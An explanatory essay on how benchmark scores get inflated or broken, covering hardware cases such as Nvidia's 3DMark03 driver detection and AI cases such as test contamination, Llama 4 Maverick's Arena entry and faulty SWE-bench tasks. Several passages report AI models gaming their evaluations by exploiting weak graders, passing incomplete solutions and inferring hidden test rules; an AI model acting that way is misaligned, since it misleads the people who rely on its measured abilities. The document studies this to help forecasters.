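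Charts that date results by when the hardware became available can also put the gain in the wrong year. One of the annotated results is for an xFusion server whose hardware went on sale in April 2021. The company tested it in March 2023 with a compiler from 2022, and it scored 282. If the 9% estimate holds for this machine, it would have scored about 259 without the optimisation. Such a chart would show the gain in 2021, before that version of the compiler existed. SPEC has kept the annotated results in its database for historical reference, so anyone who downloads the data has to filter them out.

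### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

Some products detect a test and skip part of the work. This is easier to explain with graphics cards, because some of the skipped work would be visible on the screen. In May 2003 Futuremark, which then published the 3DMark benchmark, accused Nvidia of building such detection into its drivers, the software that passes a program's drawing instructions to the graphics card.

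3DMark03 showed animated scenes from a camera that moved along a fixed path, and it measured how quickly a graphics card drew them. Members of Futuremark's paid testing programme had a version that let them steer the camera. When they left the fixed path on Nvidia cards, the sky ended abruptly in one test and stars left smears in another.

Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight features of the benchmark that the drivers detected. Most were shaders, small programs that run on the graphics card. A vertex shader calculates where the points of an object appear, and a pixel shader calculates the colour of each dot in the picture.

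| What the driver recognised | What it then did |
|---|---|
| The loading screen | Ignored an instruction to clear the back buffer |
| A vertex shader in game test 2 | Cleared the buffer only when the standard camera views showed outer space |
| A vertex shader for the sky in game test 4 | Added two clip planes |
| The pixel shader for water in game test 4 | Replaced it with a more efficient one |
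| A pixel shader for the sky in game test 4 | Replaced it with a more efficient one |
| A vertex shader in game test 1 | Unknown, but the frame rate fell when Futuremark prevented recognition |
| A vertex shader in game test 3 | Ignored an instruction to clear the back buffer |
| Vertex and pixel shaders in the feature tests | Unknown, but one result fell by more than half when Futuremark prevented recognition |

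The back buffer is the memory where the card assembles the next picture. A program normally wipes the previous picture from it before drawing. Skipping this step saves time, but old stars remain on the screen as smears unless the new picture covers every dot. The driver's instructions matched the standard camera path, so viewers saw no smears during a normal test.

A clip plane is a boundary beyond which the card draws nothing. Nvidia's driver placed two of them just outside the camera's usual view, so that the card didn't have to process sky viewers would never see. This works only if Nvidia knows in advance where the camera will go, as it would in a benchmark but not in a game.

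The replaced shaders are more debatable. The new water shader produced a similar but not identical picture, and on some systems it more than doubled the frame rate early in the test. Drivers can also replace the shaders in popular games, which does benefit players. Futuremark objected that 3DMark was supposed to give every card the same work, and that the hardware maker had no right to change the picture.

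To measure the total effect, Futuremark made trivial changes to the benchmark's code so that the drivers no longer recognised its shaders. Swapping two registers, where a shader keeps the numbers it is working on, was usually enough. The altered shaders did the same work and drew the same picture, but the score on a test system with a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679.

Futuremark described the fall from 5,806 to 4,679 as a 24.1% drop, but it used the wrong base. The score fell by 19.4% of its original value. The original score was 24.1% higher than the clean one, which is the right figure for a forecaster who wants to know how much detection inflated the score.

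The composite score of a rival card, ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro, fell by only 1.9%, which was within Futuremark's 3% margin of error. But nearly all of the loss came from game test 4, where the result fell by 8.2%. Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had also recognised that test and altered it somehow.

Futuremark had a commercial interest in defending its product. Nvidia had also left Futuremark's membership programme, and Futuremark denied that the audit was revenge. But it released the altered benchmark as a public update, so others could repeat the comparison. In a joint statement the following month, the two companies described the driver design as application-specific optimisation, not cheating, but this didn't change the measured difference between the two scores.

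A later Nvidia driver raised the FX 5900 Ultra's score on the corrected benchmark from 4,729 to 5,715, and Tom's Hardware reported that the optimisations that the update had disabled were active again. The detailed results are consistent with this. Game test 4 ran 77% faster and the pixel shader test about two and a half times as fast, but the card's basic rate of filling the screen did not change. However, a driver that ran all shaders better could have produced some of the same pattern. Testers could have checked by making new trivial changes to the benchmark and running it again.

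This card's scores fell by a fifth and then went back up by a fifth on the same hardware. In a trend line, each change appears as a step on the date a new driver or benchmark build came out. Futuremark knew of no driver with these mechanisms from before 3DMark03's launch, so the earliest scores were probably clean and the later ones were not. To keep such steps out of a series, an analyst needs to know which driver and benchmark build produced each score.

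### Changing what should not matter

Futuremark's method works for almost any benchmark. The investigator changes something that should not affect the result, such as the order of two registers or the name of a file, and checks whether the score changes. If the score falls, the product was probably detecting that specific test and responding to it differently. Researchers have applied the same idea to AI models by altering test questions.

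A fall in the score is convincing only after two checks. The change may make the benchmark slower, so the investigator should also try it on products that nobody suspects. In Futuremark's audit, the ATI card's score fell only slightly, which showed that the new code was not much harder to run. The fall must also be clearly larger than the normal variation between repeated runs. Nvidia's score fell by 19.4%, well beyond the 3% margin.

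A score that stays steady after a small change to the test is weaker evidence than one that falls. The driver might still detect the test, for example if it recognised a scene by its general structure. The method can also miss targeted optimisation. Someone who had renamed every variable in matrix300, or increased the size of the matrices from 300 to 310, would have found that cache blocking still worked and the score was just as high. Running different programs exposes that distortion by showing how much of the gain carries over. On the Powerstation 550, eight of ten programs gained essentially nothing.

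SPEC's 1.75% check is a weak form of this second method, because it looks for only one outside program that benefits. A forecaster would want the average gain on a broad sample of programs that nobody had used for tuning. If a compiler raises the benchmark score by 20%, most of that gain is real progress for customers if the sample improves by 15% on average, but hardly any of it is if the sample improves by 1%.

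### A hard case for wide applicability

In March 2026 Intel released its Binary Optimization Tool, which rewrites the instructions of finished programs to suit particular Intel processors. It worked only on a short list of programs, all of them games except Geekbench 6, a popular processor benchmark. Primate Labs, the benchmark's developer, reported in its notice *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) that the tool raised some component scores by up to 40% and overall scores by up to 8%.

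Primate Labs then investigated how the tool worked. Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* reports an overall gain of 5.5% on a laptop. Several components of the benchmark gained nothing, but one that processes high-contrast photographs gained 28.5%. In that component, the tool had replaced many scalar instructions, which handle one number at a time, with vector instructions, which handle several at once. Over 100 runs, scalar instructions fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion, and vector instructions rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion.

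The tool identified programs by a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes whenever the file does. When Primate Labs tried a newer build, Geekbench 6.7, the gain disappeared. Switching builds should not have mattered, so this showed that the speed-up depended on recognising one exact file.

Unlike Nvidia's driver, Intel's tool did not skip parts of the benchmark's task. Intel also disclosed the Geekbench support in its guide for reviewers and left the tool off by default, according to HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results*.

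SPEC's rules don't govern Geekbench, but applying them to the tool shows where the criterion is hard to use. The tool recognises a benchmark by its checksum, which looks like the signature detection that SPEC bans, but it also speeds up independent programs. In June 2026 Intel added seven games and claimed an average gain of 12% on them (Roach, 2026, *Intel expands new game-boosting iBOT software with seven more games*). That brought the number of supported games to 19 (Silva, *Intel expands Binary Optimization Tool compatibility list with seven new games*). If those gains are real, they are far above SPEC's 1.75%. The tool would then meet the conditions for both a ban and clearance, which leaves the decision to judgement.

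That judgement depends on how one describes the technique. Intel's tool converts scalar instructions to vector instructions, which is one of the most general optimisations and one that compilers do routinely. But it also relies on a list of approved files, each with its own tuned version, which is very narrow.

Primate Labs argued that the tool covered too few applications for the boosted scores to represent typical use, and for measuring progress this was the better argument. The 5.5% gain in Geekbench exaggerated the tool's effect only for unsupported programs, which are nearly everything people run. For the newly supported games, Intel claims a larger gain of 12%. If Intel extended the tool to most common software, the gain would become ordinary progress, and a benchmark that excluded it would understate the processors' speed.

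The tool probably adds a small, blurred step to a trend line, because only some users would have switched it on. At first Primate Labs could not tell which results came from those users, so it put a warning on every Geekbench 6 processor result from chips that supported the tool, including results from people who had never used it. Nasir reports in *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores* that version 6.7 detects the tool and marks such runs as invalid. A series that starts with that version and leaves out invalid runs should therefore contain no step.

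## AI developers who tuned models to the test

An AI model can gain an advantage on a benchmark by accident, because some of the examples it learns from may come from the test, whereas a graphics driver gains one only if someone writes code for that purpose. AI developers have also sought this advantage deliberately, as hardware makers did.

### Four ways to gain points

Contamination can be unintentional, because developers train models on vast collections of web pages, where people have posted benchmark questions, answers and worked solutions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that a developer can put test items in the training data on purpose or by collecting web pages indiscriminately.

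Most leading developers don't publish their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out, so outsiders can rarely search it for test questions and rely on indirect signs instead. A contaminated model may continue a test question word for word, lose accuracy when someone rewords the questions, or do worse on questions published after its training data ended. Researchers can also hide part of a test item, such as one of the answer options, and ask the model to supply it, since knowing the subject rarely reveals how the examiner worded each option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried a test of this kind on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated problems.

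A developer can also train on material that resembles the test, which is the AI version of targeted optimisation. This is deliberate when a developer orders thousands of exercises in a benchmark's style. But a team may get the same result without meaning to inflate a score if it tries several mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best benchmark average. The model can't recite test questions it has never seen, and it may do just as well on new questions in the same style. Questions written by other people, or tasks with altered requirements, are more likely to expose the problem.

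A company that enters a special version of a model has chosen to do so, but it may not intend to mislead, because AI companies routinely try out experimental models. If the company also releases a public version, anyone can run it on the same test and compare the results.

Finally, a model can exploit the program that marks its answers. If a coding benchmark's tests check only part of the requested feature, an incomplete solution passes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards a model for passing automatic tests also rewards shortcuts that pass them. The best way to detect this is to read the model's working and have people mark a sample of the answers that passed. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a warning sign in transcripts of biology tasks. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, constantly referred to a "grader",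 even in tasks that had none.

A model can also lose points when a marking program doesn't accept the format of a correct answer. In April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Its overall score for Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta could have gained about as many points by teaching the model only the expected format.

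### How much contamination can add

Some researchers have contaminated models on purpose to measure the effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further in different ways. It trained one copy on six complete benchmarks, each repeated three times, along with 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows that copy's scores on three mathematics tests and its average on all six benchmarks.

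| Further training | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 ordinary examples | 21.7% | 34.0% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 ordinary examples plus the tests | 40.0% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million ordinary examples | 60.0% | 37.5% | 92.5% | 61.2% |

Contamination added 10.8 points on average, while a large amount of legitimate training added 18.7. The gain from contamination ranged from nothing on AMC to 18 points on AIME. On Minerva, the contaminated model beat the one with far more legitimate training, so a buyer using that test alone would probably have chosen the wrong model.

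*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examined an earlier stage, when a model first learns from web text. Adding a single copy of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the training text produced better results than the researchers' formula predicted for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. The largest model tested had 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Commercial models are many times larger and train on far more text, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

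### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Scout and a larger model, Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as Arena was then called. That version of Maverick ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the model that people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta described the Arena entry in small print as "optimized for conversationality".

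Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including users' questions and votes. In these contests, the model consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the public version as more concise.

Arena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it came below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The 30-place difference may exaggerate the gap in quality, because models close together on Arena's list often have nearly the same rating.

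Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap. When Arena adjusted ratings for such features with its "style control" setting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, although the adjusted and ordinary rankings aren't strictly comparable. Voters may also have liked things the setting doesn't adjust for, such as a friendlier tone, or the experimental version may have given better answers.

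A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, said a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test sets was "simply not true". He said the uneven quality users had noticed came from implementations that still needed stabilising.

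Arena said in a statement that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also announced a change to its rules. The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken the existing rules.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his remarks. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His account fits what was already public about the Arena entry, but it is weak evidence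 of anything more.

The rating of 1,417 accurately reflected voters' preference for that model's answers. A forecaster can use it as evidence of what Meta could build for chat in April 2025, but not as evidence about the model Meta released. On the combined index described in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the public version ranked 15th of 101 models at release.

### Training on Arena's questions

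*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a developer could gain by training on data from Arena. Companies that enter models receive many of the questions that users ask those models, and the paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. Those questions partly predict the next month's test, since 7.3% of the questions that users sent in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

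The team gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of further training and varied only the share of the training data that came from Arena. It then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that Arena users had submitted. For each question, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with Llama 3.1 8B's and picked the better one. The team also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to see whether any gain extended to questions unlike Arena's.

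| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, and nearly three quarters of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. Against the same opponent, that increase corresponds to about 200 rating points under the Bradley-Terry formula. MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was highly specific to Arena, but MMLU is a single multiple-choice exam and would not show an improvement in how clearly a model answers open questions.

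LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a static set of questions marked by an AI model, with no human votes, and that the experiment therefore doesn't support any claim about gains on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's.

Arena is right to question the size of the gain. A high correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that training on Arena data would raise human voters' ratings as much as it raised GPT-4o's, so the result is no reason to expect a 200-point gain on the live leaderboard. But a modest change in training data still greatly improved a model's answers to the Arena-style questions in ArenaHard, at least as judged by GPT-4o. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. They disclosed this in the paper, where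 they also criticised Meta for testing 27 private variants before the Llama 4 launch.

### New questions in place of old ones

Researchers can measure score inflation with a new version of a test, as they did for ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers kept the set private so that it wouldn't leak into training data.

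They checked in three ways that the two sets were equally difficult. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two older models that could not have been trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, however, dropped little or not at all. Even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

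Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models did well either because their developers filtered the training data more carefully or because the models had become able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a contaminated model's score can still be accurate. But GSM8K was already easy for the best models, which scored above 95%, so memorised answers could add very little to their scores.

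More recent studies cover harder tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase file names. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

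These drops are notable because DeepSWE's makers tried to prevent contamination. According to Epoch AI, they wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public software projects. The drops could come from practice on similar tasks, but the alterations may also have made the tasks harder. Repeating the experiment on models that finished training before DeepSWE existed would help to separate these explanations, as Zhang and colleagues did with older models.

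*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also found more specific evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Its hidden tests require each voice to stay within a certain range, which the instructions don't mention. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges correctly. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An AI judge identified these cases, and the study didn't measure how many points the hidden rules were worth.

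The same study tested four base models, which are models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, although neither the questions nor the answers were in the input. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced the misspelling "examble".

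The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Original average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is too harsh to establish that it was the weakest. It gives no credit for problems the model could have solved anyway, and it lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. But it also misses any test item that influenced a model without appearing word for word in its output. The most useful finding is that two of the four models did nearly as well as the others while reproducing very little of the test material, so a high score on these tests doesn't require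 heavy contamination. Which model holds the record matters a great deal to a forecaster who plots only the best score each year.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as part of the company's work on tracking how well models can act autonomously, and other developers soon cited it in their launches. The benchmark contains 500 tasks from 12 public software projects written in Python. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. Its solution must pass tests that the model can't see.

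In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Many tests required details missing from the task description, such as the exact name of a new function, and others checked for extra features. If no model could pass the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

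OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human programmer's fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some tasks. In one example, Gemini did so given only the task's identification number.

The two faults make each other worse. A model can guess the function name that an unfair test requires if it has seen the original fix, but not if it only understands the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the record had risen in six months. Older models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't show that the whole rise was false.

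OpenAI's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that further gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in practical software development. OpenAI showed that leading models had seen some of the tasks, but it didn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce or how far scores would fall without those tasks. Some of the knowledge the models used was also the kind that human programmers have. In one "almost impossible" task, GPT-5.2 used its knowledge of the release notes for Django, a popular web framework, to work out what the hidden tests would check.

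As a replacement, OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer tasks. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then the leading score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

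An 80.3% score is surprisingly high for a test with so many broken tasks. OpenAI's human reviewers marked 34.1% of tasks as broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task easier to pass. Most of the other 24.7% had overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. A model that failed that entire 24.7% and passed everything else would score 75.3%, so the leading model must have passed some tasks reviewers thought were unfair. It may have filled in the missing requirements correctly or been trained on the original code, or the reviewers may have been too harsh.

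OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically to test models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a standard for existing benchmarks too. Every leaderboard would publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would help forecasters check whether score inflation was growing.

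### When tuning is improvement

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena also defended tuning more broadly. It argued that any sizeable boost to an Arena score "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models.

The defence succeeds when the test closely resembles the work people want done and the gain carries over to new examples of that work. Many people use AI models for everyday chat, so training on real users' questions is sensible product development. If the resulting model won more votes from new users asking new questions, a forecaster could count that as progress in everyday chat.

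ERNIE's HumanEval score doesn't count as evidence of AI progress, because reproducing answers to old programming exercises doesn't help anyone write a new program. Maverick's Arena rating doesn't count either. Even if the experimental version that received the rating was a real improvement, the public got a different model.

The evidence about Moonshot's Kimi models is less clear. LatchBio found that Kimi K3, whose coding scores rivalled those of the best models, performed close to the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6 on biology tasks. Moonshot may have tuned the model to coding tests, or it may simply have built a good coding model. The next version, K3.1 Pro, scored about four fifths as high on the altered DeepSWE tasks as on the originals, which suggests that most of its coding ability is real. To measure growth, an analyst would also need to know whether that fraction was the same for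 earlier models.

### Gains on unpublished problems

Models have improved enormously on problems that nobody has published, which should not have happened if contamination explained most of the rise in AI scores. The ARC-AGI tests are visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, and official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep off the internet. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, also keeps most of its questions private. Epoch AI lists these results for the public version of Llama 4 Maverick and for the best model to date.

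| Test | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 4% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% | 96% |
| SimpleBench | 28% | 95% |

Maverick was not the best model of its time, so the table somewhat overstates how far the frontier has moved. Developers can also tune their models on published puzzles of the same kind, and the organisers have to send some private questions to companies' servers to test their models. Some tuning has probably contributed to these scores. But the largest average loss among the four base models was 16.6 points, under a deliberately severe adjustment. Subtracting that much from each of the best scores would still leave gains of about 50 to 80 points.

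## Version changes and the joining of old and new scores

A trend in scores can also break without any tuning, because the people who run a benchmark sometimes change its tasks, scale or rules. Scores from before and after such a change, called a version break, differ in meaning. Analysts try to repair these breaks by linking, which means converting scores from different tests or versions to one scale, using the results of systems tested on both.

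### PassMark's version 10

In March 2020 PassMark released version 10 of its test software, which had used mostly the same code since 2012. PassMark's *Why do results from PerformanceTest V10 differ from previous releases?* describes the change as probably the company's biggest overhaul of its algorithms in 20 years. PassMark switched to a newer compiler, fixed bugs that had slowed some tests down and replaced an unpopular encryption method with a more common one. The new tests use instructions that only modern processors have, although the newest of these affect only a small part of the score. The tests also push more data through the processor, so PassMark expected older chips with a small cache or slow memory to do worse.

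PassMark warned that individual test results from PerformanceTest 10 were not comparable with those from version 9. But it scaled the combined score, the CPU Mark, back to version 9 levels. It called the old and new CPU Marks "somewhat comparable", more so when comparing chips from the same era than when comparing an old chip with a new one. The new version had widened the gap between old and modern chips, making the old ones look worse.

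Rescaling multiplies every score by the same number, so it can restore the average level but not the ratio between two chips. Suppose a 2020 chip is twice as fast as a 2015 chip, and they score 10,000 and 5,000 in version 9. In version 10 the new chip still scores 10,000, but the old one drops by 22% to 3,900. The new chip now appears 2.56 times as fast. Over the five years, real growth of 15% a year looks like 21%.

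If most current software uses the newer instructions and moves more data, version 10's higher figure may still describe the difference between the chips better than version 9's. But growth in version 9 scores and growth in version 10 scores are different quantities, and a series that switches from one to the other in 2020 mixes them.

The version change caused more trouble for the test that uses a single processor core. In frag_lez's *Single Thread Score rating* (2020), a thread on PassMark's forum, a company administrator explained that the new version performed roughly three times as many operations per second on the same hardware. PassMark had begun to show these results on its charts without rescaling them. It soon decided this was a mistake, returned to the version 9 results and planned a patch to scale the new ones down. For a few days, someone copying figures from the site could have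 concluded that processors had tripled in speed.

The administrator then posted early results for many chips, each with at least three version 10 samples. Individual chips' scores changed a good deal, but the average barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out.

| Processor (launch year) | Version 9 | Version 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Phenom II X4 965 (2009) | 1,181 | 1,341 | +13% |
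| Intel Core i7-2600K (2011) | 1,941 | 1,703 | −12% |
| AMD Ryzen 5 2600 (2018) | 2,004 | 2,090 | +4% |
| Intel Core i9-9900K (2018) | 2,889 | 2,955 | +2% |
| AMD Ryzen 5 3600 (2019) | 2,804 | 2,369 | −16% |

On this test, the old Phenom gained ground, while the newest chip in the table lost the most. The Ryzen 5 3600 was 40% faster than its predecessor, the 2600, in version 9 but only 13% faster in version 10. An analyst measuring AMD's progress between those two generations would get a figure about three times as large from version 9 as from version 10.

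PassMark argued that 13% was much more plausible. Several users disagreed, and one posted results from a rendering program in which the newer Ryzen chips kept up with Intel's best. The administrator had cited the same program to defend version 10. It ran about 20% slower on AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X than on Intel's Core i7-9700K, and he said version 10 showed a gap of 22%. But he used scores that his own table lists under version 9. The version 10 scores give a gap of 20%, which is even closer to the rendering result. This comparison still doesn't settle the argument, because the users were complaining about the newer Ryzen generation and the 2700X belongs to the older one.

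### Changes of scale, content and rules

Benchmark makers have good reasons to revise their tests. Products may have improved until they all score near the maximum, or finish the work too quickly to be timed accurately, as happened with matrix300. New hardware may have features that the old test never uses. In AI, the questions may have leaked into training data.

All of these revisions help buyers, but they hurt forecasters because hardly anyone retests old products on the new version, and new products soon have scores only on that version.

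How much a revision disrupts comparisons between old and new scores depends on what changed. A change of scale alters the scores but not the tasks the benchmark runs. When SPEC picks a faster reference machine, as it did for its 2026 processor suites, every score gets smaller, but anyone who knows the reference times can reverse the rescaling exactly.

A change of content alters the tasks a chip performs, as when PassMark swapped encryption methods. An old chip's score on the new task can't be calculated from its old score alone. Somebody has to run the new test on the old chip or estimate the result from similar chips.

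A rule change keeps the tasks but alters how people may run them or how the organisers mark the answers. Artificial Analysis made one when it began accepting the answer format for which Llama 4 Scout had lost points. Rule changes are easy to overlook because the benchmark keeps its name and questions.

### How linking works

Without a link between the scores from different versions, SPEC's record cannot be used to study long trends. Wang and colleagues give an average integer speed score of 44.67 for machines tested with the 2006 suite and 8.93 for machines tested with the 2017 suite. A reader who treated these figures as one series would conclude that computers had become 80% slower.

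The simplest way to join two suites takes four steps.

1. Find the machines that have a score under both suites.
2. Divide each machine's new score by its old score.
3. Take the geometric mean of these ratios, which gives a conversion constant.
4. Multiply the constant by the old score of every machine that took only the old suite.

Here is the calculation for three invented machines.

| Machine | Old suite | New suite | New ÷ old |
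|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | 10.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 25 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

The constant is 0.20, the cube root of 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.16. An earlier machine's score of 15 on the old suite converts to 3 on the new one, so a later machine with a new score of 12 counts as four times as fast. Unlike an ordinary average of the ratios, the geometric mean has the advantage that converting a score forwards and then backwards returns the original number.

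The three machines also show how far off a conversion can be. Machine B's old score converts to 8, but the machine actually scored 10, and Machine C's converts to 5, but it actually scored 4.

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of error for SPEC's integer speed scores. They converted old scores and checked how much of the variation in the real new scores the converted ones explained. This share is R², where 1 means perfect prediction. They also tried a regression, which lets the conversion differ from machine to machine:

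log(new score ÷ old score) = β₀ + β₁ × log(old score) + β₂ × system factor

The system factor can be a property such as clock speed or the number of cores. If β₁ and β₂ are zero, every machine gets the same conversion factor. If β₁ is 0.1, a machine with twice another's old score gets a conversion factor about 7% higher, which would make sense if the new suite favours fast machines.

| Transition | R², one constant | R², regression |
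|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 suite | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 2000 to 2006 suite | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 2006 to 2017 suite | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The regression did clearly better than the constant at the first transition, slightly better at the next and slightly worse at the last. Wang and colleagues decided the regression wasn't worth the extra work and used the constant.

An R² of 0.70 to 0.83 is good enough for a trend across many machines but poor for comparing one old machine with one new one. It also applies only to machines similar to those with both scores, so a constant that works well for computers from 2006 may work badly for ones from 2000.

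Errors also multiply along the chain. If each of the three constants were 10% too high, the 1995 scores would be 33% too high on the 2017 scale. Spread over 22 years, this would lower measured growth by only about 1.3% a year. Fairly crude links can therefore be good enough for a long series, but in a series of two or three years the same error could hide the trend.

### Preshing's series

A well-known use of linking is Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), a blog post about how sharply gains in single-core speed had slowed since the mid-2000s. Published estimates differed. Bill Dally of Nvidia had put recent growth at about 5% a year, while a graph from AMD's Chuck Moore suggested that single-core performance had begun to fall.

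Preshing downloaded 5,052 SPEC results for 715 processor models, covering 17 years and three suites. Many testers had used automatic parallelisation, which inflates scores on programs such as libquantum. Leaving out all of those results would have removed every Intel Core i3, i5 and i7 processor, so Preshing instead dropped the six programs that seemed to benefit most and took the geometric mean of the rest.

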